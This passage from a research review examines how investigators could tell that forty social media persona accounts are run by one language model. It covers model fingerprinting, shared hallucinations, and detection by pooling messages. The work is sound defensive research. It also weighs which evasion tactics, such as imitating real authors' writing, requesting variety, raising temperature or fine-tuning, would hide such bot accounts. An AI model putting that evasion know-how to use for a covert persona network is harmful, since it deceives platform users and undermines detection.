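A false citation shared by two accounts could be strong evidence that one model wrote for both, because two people are very unlikely to invent the same book. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models that produced false references at rates from 14% to 95%. It also distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with a wrong author, year or title. These rates don't measure how often a model invents the same reference twice, which is what would link two accounts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It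 Matters* (2026) ran each prompt three times on ten commercial models. A similar design could measure repetition, but nobody appears to have measured it across personas.

Repetition is easier to see in names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* collected stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, on average about a fifth of a model's named characters shared its most common name. The chance that two randomly chosen characters from one model had the same name averaged 7.3%, and it was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most of these were not the names that parents choose. Leo was the top name in both French stories and the French birth register, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

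Many models share some favourite names, such as Elara and Elias, which were among the top five in all four languages. Only Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber, mainly in English. If two of the forty accounts tell stories about a neighbour called Elara, that suggests AI, and a neighbour called Tiber would suggest Gemma. However, this evidence comes from fiction written without personas, and a model writing as a retired nurse may well choose a more ordinary name for her neighbour.

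Favourite numbers follow a similar pattern. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random number and calculated the exact probability of each answer instead of collecting samples. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of models compared before and after it. Tuned models favoured 7 in 28 of 33 tests that asked for a number from 1 to 10. This preference is useless for detection because people share it. In four older studies, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 from the digits 0 to 9.

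The models diverged on larger ranges, where no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests. When asked for a number from 1 to 30 in a fixed answer format, one small Gemma model chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1. Tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10. If that habit carried over to the prices and dates that personas make up, their anecdotes would contain too few round numbers. Ansari tested only direct requests for a random number, so this is a guess.

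Xiao and colleagues asked their personas questions that had no correct answers. A similar experiment with factual questions, names and numbers, plus a comparison group of real people, would fill most of the gaps in the evidence.

### Refusals and broken roles

A model sometimes refuses a request or drops its persona and speaks as the Assistant. Leaked refusals helped researchers find the fox8 botnet on Twitter. Such a refusal is strong evidence of AI, because people seldom announce that they are language models. But it identifies a particular model only if models refuse in different ways or at different points.

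Some evidence suggests that personas from one model share a tendency to either decline or guess when asked about events after the model's cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues measured how often models declined to answer questions about events after their last measured cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, Grok-4 77%, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. The models that seldom declined mostly guessed, so their personas would make false statements where another model's personas would decline to answer. But the prompt told every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and a persona prompt contains no such instruction. No one has tested whether the personas of one model refuse the same requests or break character at the same points.

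### Identifying a model by questioning it

Investigators may wait a long time for a rare error. If the account replies to messages, they can ask questions likely to produce one.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, developed this approach for applications that don't reveal which model they use. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions and sampling settings the application uses. Questions about the model's own training often work, even when the answers are false, because different models tend to give different false answers. With eight questions, a classifier identified the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

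Asking a model for its name is much less reliable. A version of Phi-3 identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its developer.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of the tool that stores a numerical profile of a model's answers and can recognise that model later, even if the model was not in the tool's training data. This reduces the risk of naming the wrong model from a closed list.

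Newer methods adapt to the conversation. *AdaptPrint* (2026) generates new questions from earlier replies, and outperformed earlier methods across varied instructions and sampling settings. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a "detective" model to steer the conversation so that differences in topic don't obscure the other model's habits. The paper treats identifying the underlying model as a separate task from matching two conversations to the same configuration (the same model with the same standing instructions). Matching configurations is less useful for finding a common operator here, because the forty accounts have forty biographies and therefore forty configurations. The method could show that the nurse's persona was running under two names more easily than it could link her to the trader.

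Even when accounts cooperate, their replies are imperfect evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites tests in which methods using only a model's output were clearly less reliable than methods with access to its weights. Investigators of social media accounts rarely have that access.

Investigators may not get replies either. Pasquini and colleagues assumed an application that passes every question to the model and returns the answer. An account that only publishes scheduled posts doesn't reply, and if the operator reads the messages first, the investigator gets only what the operator chooses to send. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) uses the term "blind fingerprinting" for identifying a model from its output alone, which is the only kind of fingerprinting possible when an account never replies.

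## Whether prompting or sampling can hide the shared traits

When an account never replies, an investigator has only the traits in its posts to work with. The operator can try to remove those traits by asking the model for variety, changing how the software samples, or giving the model real people's writing to imitate. These methods might make the forty accounts' ideas more varied, make their wording more varied, or remove the signature that shows one model wrote for them all. Most experiments measure the variety of ideas or wording, but identifying the model depends on the signature.

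### Spreading out without hiding

Take one trait, the average length of a sentence. Suppose people's posts average 14 words per sentence and a model's average 18, and both vary from post to post with a standard deviation of 2. Plotted on a graph, the two sets of posts form bell curves that overlap around 16. If a detector treats longer sentences as a sign of AI, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{AI}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{AI}}^2+\sigma_{\text{human}}^2}}\right)$$

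where $\mu$ is an average, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With these numbers the AUC is about 0.92.

Suppose the operator now asks for variety, and the model's standard deviation doubles to 4. Some posts have longer sentences and others shorter ones, so any measure of diversity will rise. But the average is still 18 words per sentence, and the AUC falls only to about 0.81. The extra spread also makes posts that average six words per sentence more common among the model's posts than among people's, and a detector that learns this can recover some of its lost accuracy.

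Suppose instead that the model's average moves to 14 while its standard deviation stays at 2. The AUC drops to 0.5, which shows that a signature can vanish even when the model's posts remain as alike as before.

Real texts have thousands of measurable traits. If a request for variety changes the topics and imagery but not the sentence length, a detector that uses sentence length keeps its full accuracy, however high the texts' diversity score is.

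### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For 100 of these requests, they gathered 50 answers from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the embeddings of one model's 50 answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

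Min-p sampling, which adjusts its cutoff for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, made near-identical answers less common, but 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

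Schaeffer and colleagues asked what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues had offered one point of reference, the scores of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that this range only shows the scale and is not a matched baseline.

A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among answers that Jiang's team had shared. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when the researchers sorted the ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label each text.

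| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas, min-p sampling | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the pairs in the last row scored above it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

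The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If each model gave only its own kind of answer, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the choice of model made no difference, they would come from about 22 of the 25 models, as 50 answers drawn at random would. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent human writers.

Neither team had human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have called time a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may only be copying them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The most important comparison, between models and people, may therefore become harder as more people use these models.

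The two teams also disagree about how many alternatives a plain request already produces. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as two groups, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In 2,150 answers from Jiang's models, rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. Rivers also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues use the rare metaphors to argue that a better request can bring out more variety.

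That argument is weaker for personas than for creative writing in general, because a persona, such as a retired nurse posting about the passing years, will normally use only one metaphor. Most of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to list several at once. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the overall variety was lower than if two metaphors had been equally common.

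### What rewording the request changed

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether better requests help. They chose five rewordings in advance and gave each to 15 models on 12 topics, collecting 50 answers every time. One of their measures, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction $i$, the effective rank is

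$$R=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Variation that splits evenly between two directions gives an $R$ of 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

| Measure | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, answers from all models | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers that the labelling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |
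| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Answer length does not explain these gains, since the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers. The disguise view is therefore right that operators can get more variety by asking for it.

The variety of ideas increased much less than the spread did. The most common idea became less common, but the effective number of ideas rose by less than one, which could easily be chance. The unclassified answers may contain new ideas that the labels missed, or they may just be obscure. Either way, forty accounts complaining about parking fees might make the same few complaints in much more colourful language.

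Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the rewordings made the models harder to identify. With the rewordings, each model's answers spread out more, but by one of three measures the models' average positions moved no further apart. As with the sentence lengths, a wider spread around the same averages would make any single answer harder to attribute without removing the signature.

### Alike on average, yet easy to tell apart

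The similarity score at the centre of this dispute barely changes with whether the same model wrote both texts. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests and found a similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two models did. This small difference does not by itself show that the embeddings contain no model signature.

Modarres and colleagues found that a classifier could identify which of eight models had written an answer 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They took half of their prompts from Jiang's collection and used the same embedding. When they subtracted the average of all eight models' answers to each prompt, accuracy rose to 84%. Investigators can't normally make this correction because it requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt. But the improvement shows that much of the similarity between answers comes from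 the shared prompt, and that the models differ clearly once its effect is removed.

These results are compatible because a similarity score combines all the numbers in an embedding, and topic affects that score most. A classifier can learn which numbers differ between models and give those more weight. So it can detect that different models wrote two answers even when their similarity score is 0.8.

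Rewriting the answers weakened the signature but did not remove it. Using all their types of evidence together, Modarres and colleagues identified the model 81% of the time from the original answers and 72% of the time after another model had paraphrased them in full. Stripping formatting, capital letters and punctuation from the paraphrases reduced accuracy to 56%, still more than four times the rate expected from guessing.

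Newer models give even clearer evidence that similar output can remain identifiable. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. They gave frontier models one text at a time and asked who had written it, without examples or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

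For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, much as Ko and colleagues' detector confused other Chinese models with American ones. An operator who uses one of these models may therefore hide which model it is without a special prompt, although the text can still look AI-generated.

Desai and colleagues also separated a text's ideas from its wording. In one of their datasets, people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. New wording, even a person's, therefore does not necessarily hide where the ideas came from. But these were whole stories with plots, and a short complaint about a car park gives a detector much less to analyse.

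### When copies of a model try to differ

An operator could also tell every persona to avoid saying what the others say. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, using games from economics. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a flower, a disease and nine other things. One group only had to give valid answers. Another earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third for differing from one. The table shows how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

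| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When the models were instructed to differ, their agreement fell by more than half but was still about seven times as high as people's. If forty copies of an average model each named a flower while trying to differ, about 211 of the 780 pairs would match, compared with about 31 among forty people.

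The matches that remain may also be more informative. Under the neutral instruction, two copies of one model were 1.6 times as likely to agree as two different models. When both were asked to differ, they were three times as likely. These figures are rough because they average over very different questions and models, but they suggest that a request for variety can remove the answers that all models share and leave more of the answers particular to one model.

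Ballestero and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning to see why they failed. The models often recognised that they should avoid obvious answers and looked for obscure ones, but copies that reason the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. A player who chooses at random from $n$ options will match any partner only $1/n$ of the time, without having to predict what the partner will do.

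The models could list many valid answers, and when told to choose at random in a separate task, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Part of the problem therefore comes from how models respond to an instruction to differ, and other instructions can reduce it. When told to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Models trained to reason step by step generally did better. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, so current models may do better.

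In the most relevant version of the experiment, the researchers gave 14 of the models 50 personas, each with the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of a real participant. This moved the models' rates of agreement closer to people's, but when trying to differ, copies of a model still agreed significantly more often than people did. Between different models, the personas did not improve performance on that task. The personas contained only those five facts, with no opinions or sample posts, so a fuller biography might do more. But the longer profiles that Xiao and colleagues used did not prevent collapse either.

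Changing the sampling temperature had less effect than one might expect. In the ten models that allowed the test, the lowest temperature raised agreement in every game. The highest temperature lowered agreement, but by too little to rule out chance, and people were still better at differing from one another. Some models had to be excluded because their output became unintelligible at extreme settings, which limits how far an operator can go in practice.

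Raising the temperature does little to hide a model's preferences because it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose model A prefers "let's build" to some alternative by nine to one, and model B prefers the alternative by nine to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of these odds, which reduces both preferences to three to one. "Let's build" is then three times as likely from A as from B, down from nine times. The evidence is weaker but still favours the same model, and two such phrases together again give a factor of nine. Detectors can therefore make up for the weaker evidence if they have enough text.

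The games measure shared answers, which are part of the ideas a persona expresses. They don't show whether a classifier could still recognise a model's style when the model was trying to be different.

### Imitating real people

An operator can give each persona a real person's writing to copy, instead of asking for variety in general. If the model copied forty people perfectly, its own habits would disappear from the text.

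*Catch Me If You Can?* tested this with 400 authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. Six models each received a summary of a text by each author and five samples of that author's other writing, and had to write the text in the author's style. The researchers used software trained on human writing to judge whether the imitation and the original had the same author. They also ran four of the models without samples.

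| Kind of text | Judged to be the same author, with samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Models given samples of a journalist's writing did well on news, but models that had never seen the journalist's style did almost as well (last column), presumably because the software relied partly on subject matter, which the summary supplied. The samples helped only modestly with forum posts, which are closest to what the forty accounts write. Raising the number of samples from two to ten changed little.

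The imitations also still read like AI writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified nearly all of the human originals as human, but no more than 55% of any model's imitations in any category. For GPT-4o, the figure was below 1% outside email. Samples did help some models considerably, raising the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails classified as human from 2% to 54%. Imitation can therefore defeat a particular detector on a particular kind of text even when the model does not closely match the author.

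Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested GPT-4o against six methods from forensic linguistics. The model rewrote a text in the style of people whose emails, text messages or tweets it had seen. Each method produced a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the same author and negative if it favours different authors. Most of the scores were negative, and elaborate prompts did no better overall than a one-sentence instruction. One method gave many scores near zero, which are inconclusive.

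Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this at least partly to the model's vocabulary, which was more varied than the real authors' because the model reused favourite words and phrases less than people do. One of their measures of variety divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The fee is a scam and the council is a joke" has 11 words, of which 8 are different, for a ratio of 0.73.

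This is the clearest sign that more variety can weaken the disguise. An operator who asks for richer and less repetitive language may move the text further from how any one person writes. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and all the imitations within each genre were rewrites of the same source text, so some of the varied vocabulary could have come from that text.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, showed each model three of a reviewer's reviews, and had it review a different kind of product in the same style. They counted an imitation as successful if an embedding built to represent authorship placed it close enough to the samples to pass for the same person's work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%,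 and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded.

Gemini's success came largely from copying. Under each type of prompt, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. Telling it not to copy made little difference. An operator who used this method would leave a different kind of evidence, because older detectors of copied text were built to find sentences lifted from real people's posts.

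The operator of the forty accounts has less need than a forger to match a particular person's writing style. The nurse is invented, so nobody has a genuine sample of her writing to compare with her posts. Her posts only have to avoid the similarities to the trader's that a shared model would cause.

Gupta and Ishihara also plotted all the reviews on a two-dimensional map of style. The reviews by Gemini, Claude and the two GPT models were spread about as widely as the human ones. A classifier that used word counts still picked the correct source from seven options (the six models and the human reviewers) 87% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The same set of reviews therefore had both a human-like spread and a recognisable signature, like two wide bell curves with different centres.

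Two things weaken this result. The researchers judged the spread by eye, from a type of map that can distort distances. Several contractions, such as "don't" and "I've", also appear twice in the list of the classifier's most useful words, probably because the texts encoded apostrophes differently, so some of the accuracy may reflect typography rather than style. Gemini was the hardest model to identify, and the classifier often mislabeled its reviews as human.

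Operators who fine-tune a model or rewrite its output to defeat detectors may do much better than those who rely on prompting or sampling, since Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments in which more strategic attacks often fooled authorship software.

### Measuring both on the same texts

No experiment so far has asked a model for variety and then measured both how varied the texts became and how easily a classifier could still identify the model. Schaeffer and colleagues measured diversity but didn't train a classifier to recognise the models, while Modarres and colleagues trained one but didn't ask for variety. Gupta and Ishihara came closest, but they had no ordinary output from the same models to compare with the attempted imitations.

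A decisive test would give the same biographies to several models, once with ordinary instructions and once with a request for variety. Researchers would count the ideas, measure how much the wording varied, and run two classifiers on the varied texts, one trained on ordinary output and the other on varied output. If only the classifier trained on ordinary output failed, the signature would have changed but would still exist, and investigators would need fresh samples to find it. If both failed, the disguise view would be right about that model and that request. Texts by real people with matching biographies would show how much variety to expect.

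Part of this test needs no new data. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments produced about 54,000 metaphors from 15 known models, using six versions of the request. Someone could train a classifier to identify the model from answers to the plain request, then test it on answers to the other versions. This would show for the first time whether the rewordings that tripled the measured variety also made the models harder to recognise. It would not establish whether the same holds for the forty accounts, because metaphors are short and these were written without biographies.

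## How much detection improves when many messages are pooled

Social media posts are often shorter than the texts in these experiments. "The parking app is down again" could come from the angry father's persona, from any other model or from thousands of real drivers, because a sentence that short leaves little room for habits of wording. Even the 50-word extracts that Modarres and colleagues tested revealed little about the model, though the last 50 words of an answer were somewhat more useful than the first. But an account that posts every day soon produces far more than 50 words, and pooling its posts lets an investigator use all of them.

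### Why weak evidence adds up

Suppose a detector gives every message a score, and the scores of AI messages and human messages form two bell curves of equal spread. If $d$ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the formula for the AUC becomes

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Now suppose the detector averages the scores of $n$ messages from each account. The gap between the AI average and the human average stays the same. But an unusually high score for one message tends to cancel an unusually low score for another, so the averages vary less than single scores do. If the messages are independent, their standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which multiplies $d$ by $\sqrt n$:

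$$\text{AUC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt n}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

| AUC for one message | 5 messages | 20 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.995 | above 0.999 |

Pooling a hundred messages can make a detector useful even if it is barely better than guessing on one message, but pooling doesn't help a detector that is no better than guessing.

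### From single messages to whole accounts

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, measured the gain from pooling on real accounts. To get realistic training data, they first had language models imitate real people. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. One model summarised each user's earlier posts as a short persona. Two others, Gemma-3n-E4B (8 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), then wrote what that user might have posted at the same point in the same discussion. In one version, the models also received similar conversations from the user's past. This produced about 264,000 pairs, each containing a real message and an imitation.

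The researchers fine-tuned three small language models to tell the two apart. On messages from new users, these detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for existing detectors. The table shows how the conditions affected one of the new detectors and Fast-DetectGPT, an existing method that needs no training.

| Messages tested | Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
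| Up to 50 characters | 0.920 | 0.620 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.976 | 0.673 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.990 | 0.781 |
| Written by Gemma (8 billion weights) | 0.978 | 0.737 |
| Written by Qwen (235 billion weights) | 0.961 | 0.629 |
| Without the user's past conversations | 0.986 | 0.693 |
| With the user's past conversations | 0.953 | 0.669 |

Longer messages were easier to detect. The larger model's messages were harder to detect, but size may not be the only reason, since the two models come from different developers. Past conversations also made the imitations harder to detect. Pooling more messages can make up for this difficulty. By the formula above, Fast-DetectGPT would need 3.7 times as many independent messages to detect Qwen as well as it detects Gemma.

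The fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa had an AUC of at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it managed only 0.73.

A harder test used accounts from the fox8 botnet, which none of the detectors had trained on. The AUC of the three new detectors fell to about 0.72 per message. Trokhymovych and colleagues then averaged the scores of each account's messages. The last column of the table shows the improvement from averaging, converted by the formula into a number of independent messages.

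| Detector | AUC, one message | AUC, whole account | Equivalent independent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.720 | 0.989 | 15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.972 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.722 | 0.941 | 7 |
| Classifier using linguistic features | 0.602 | 0.907 | 26 |

A detector's accuracy on single messages is a poor guide to its accuracy on accounts. The three fine-tuned models performed almost equally well on single messages but differed more on accounts. The classifier in the last row, which used handcrafted measures of language, did little better than guessing on single messages but reached 0.907 on accounts.

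The gain matters most when AI accounts are rare. Suppose the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of people. If the scores for people and AI form bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 catches about 7% of AI messages, while one with an AUC of 0.989 catches about 82% of AI accounts. On a platform with 1,000 accounts, where the operator runs 40 and people run the rest, the better detector would catch about 33 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 10 people.

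### Why twenty messages count as ten

With 20 messages per account, mBERT's AUC on the fox8 data was about 0.97, which is lower than the formula predicts. A single-message AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.82. Pooling 20 independent messages would multiply $d$ by $\sqrt{20}$, giving about 3.7 and an AUC of 0.995. About ten independent messages would produce the observed 0.97.

The likely reason is that messages from one account resemble each other. Someone who writes formally will get a high score on message after message, and averaging cannot remove an error that every message repeats. If any two messages from the same account have correlation $\rho$ in their scores, then $n$ of them are worth

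$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces 20 messages to about ten. It also sets a ceiling of $1/\rho$, so even a thousand messages from that account would be worth fewer than 20 independent ones. These numbers are rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves.

The correlation can be much stronger. On the imitations of Reddit and Telegram users, pooling raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC only from 0.681 to 0.797, the same gain that pooling about three independent messages would give. Those users wrote in many languages, and if the language affects the score, it affects all of a user's messages alike.

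The fox8 results probably also overstate how well pooling would work today. As Trokhymovych and colleagues point out, the accounts predate today's more capable models, and researchers found them because they gave themselves away. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends training detectors on older data and testing them on newer data, because detectors often fail as bot personas change.

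### What theory allows

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance $\delta$ between AI and human writing. This is the most by which the share of AI texts that meet some criterion can exceed the share of human texts that meet it, whatever the criterion. A detector is such a criterion, so at any threshold, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most $\delta$. Applying this limit at every threshold gives

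$$\text{AUC}\le\frac12+\delta-\frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above about 0.6. The limit falls as models get better at writing like people, or as an operator trains a model to imitate a particular group.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this limit applies to a single text. With $n$ texts from one source, the relevant distance is between whole collections of AI texts and whole collections of human ones, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They put the number of independent texts needed for an AUC of $A$ at the order of

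$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

The two results are compatible, and *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both. If the distributions are bell curves and $\delta$ is 0.1, reaching an AUC of 0.99 takes about 170 independent texts. Halving $\delta$ raises that to about 690.

Those figures describe a model that differs slightly from people in all its texts. A rare but unmistakable habit can be detected with less data. If one in ten of a model's posts contained a phrase that no person ever writes, $\delta$ would also be 0.1, but 37 posts would be enough for an AUC of 0.99.

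In an experiment with news text by GPT-2, an early language model, Chakraborty and colleagues found that judging two texts together instead of one raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Averaging two independent scores would give only about 0.81, so the classifier that judged pairs must have had some other advantage. The experiment supports pooling but doesn't reliably show how much it helps.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version for texts that depend on one another, such as several sentences on one topic. Detection then takes more texts but remains possible whenever $\delta$ is above zero. Both versions treat human writing as a single distribution, but one person's posts are not a random sample of everything people write. If a retired nurse's style resembles a model's, pooling more of her posts will make the detector more confident that a model wrote them.

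### Judging an account while it keeps posting

If investigators check accounts day after day and flag each one as soon as any post looks AI-generated, they will eventually flag almost everyone, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. If a detector is right about 99% of human posts and its errors are independent, this rule will wrongly flag 63% of people within 100 posts and 95% within 300.

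Their alternative treats detection as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1. Each time the source publishes a text, the software compares the text's score with that of a known human text, and the gambler wins or loses money according to the difference. The software adjusts the stakes as it learns which way the differences tend to go. If the source's texts score the same as human texts on average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 5%. The software therefore flags the source when the gambler reaches £20. It can check after every post and still keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

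Chen and Wang also allow for differences between human writers by letting the gambler profit only from gaps larger than a chosen margin. In tests on real and AI-generated news about the 2024 Olympics, the method needed about 100 texts to identify a model when it used the best detectors and was given the right margin and score range in advance. When it had to estimate those values from the first few texts, it needed about 300 in most of the settings that worked well. With some detectors, poor estimates let false alarms exceed the limit.

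An average can also hide AI posts if a person writes the account's other posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) therefore gives its classifier several summaries of each account's scores, including the average, the spread, the highest and lowest scores, and the share above a threshold. If a model writes one post in five, the average may look ordinary even though the highest scores stand out. Pooling can also mix two authors if someone sells or automates an account. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, which looks for sudden changes in an account's style that might mean this has happened.

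### Pooling across accounts

Few accounts will post about parking 300 times, but forty accounts that each post eight times would produce 320 posts. If all forty personas share a signature, an investigator can pool their messages.

Pooling messages across accounts also avoids the limit on how much detection can improve with a single account. The nurse's quirks differ from the trader's and partly cancel, while habits that come from the model remain. With a correlation of 0.05 within each account and none between accounts, 20 messages from each of four accounts provide as much evidence as about 41 independent messages. That would raise the AUC from 0.97 for one account to above 0.999 for the group.

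This calculation assumes that the investigator already knows which accounts belong together. Searching for the group is much riskier, because a thousand accounts contain about 8 trillion possible groups of five. A test that wrongly flagged only one group in a million would still flag about 8 million groups of unrelated people.

Picking the most suspicious accounts and then pooling them leads to the same mistake. Suppose a thousand accounts all belong to people. The average score of forty chosen at random will usually be within 0.3 standard deviations of the overall average. The forty highest-scoring accounts will average about 2.2 standard deviations above it, because the investigator chose them for their scores. Treating those forty as a random group would produce what looks like overwhelming evidence of AI, even though people wrote all the messages.

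One remedy is to find a group using half of each account's messages, then test it on the other half. This removes matches caused by chance in particular messages but not those caused by lasting traits, so forty people who write formally will look alike in both halves.

It's safer to choose the group from evidence other than the text, such as which accounts follow each other. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes two recent detectors, BotLGT and LGB, that combine both kinds of evidence. They turn each account's text into an embedding and pass it along the links between accounts, so they can look for clusters that are close both in writing and in the network. But friends also follow each other and write alike, so investigators still need to compare such clusters with real communities.

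Pooling over a whole population avoids the search but estimates only how much of the text models wrote. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) used this approach to track changes in vocabulary across 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. It did so because estimates for a population can be stable even when judgements about single documents are not. Similarly, an investigator might estimate that models wrote a fifth of all posts about parking without being able to say which ones.

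### Testing whether two sets of texts have the same source

Instead of scoring accounts one by one, an investigator can compare two collections of text directly. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of texts within each collection to the similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}=\bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\bar k_{AB}$$

Here $\bar k_{AA}$ is the average similarity between two texts in collection A, $\bar k_{BB}$ is the same for B, and $\bar k_{AB}$ is the average similarity between a text in A and one in B. If all three are 0.3, the MMD is zero and the collections look alike. If $\bar k_{AB}$ is 0.2 and the other two are still 0.3, the MMD is 0.2. To see whether chance could explain that difference, the software can shuffle the texts between the two collections many times and count how often the shuffled collections differ at least that much.

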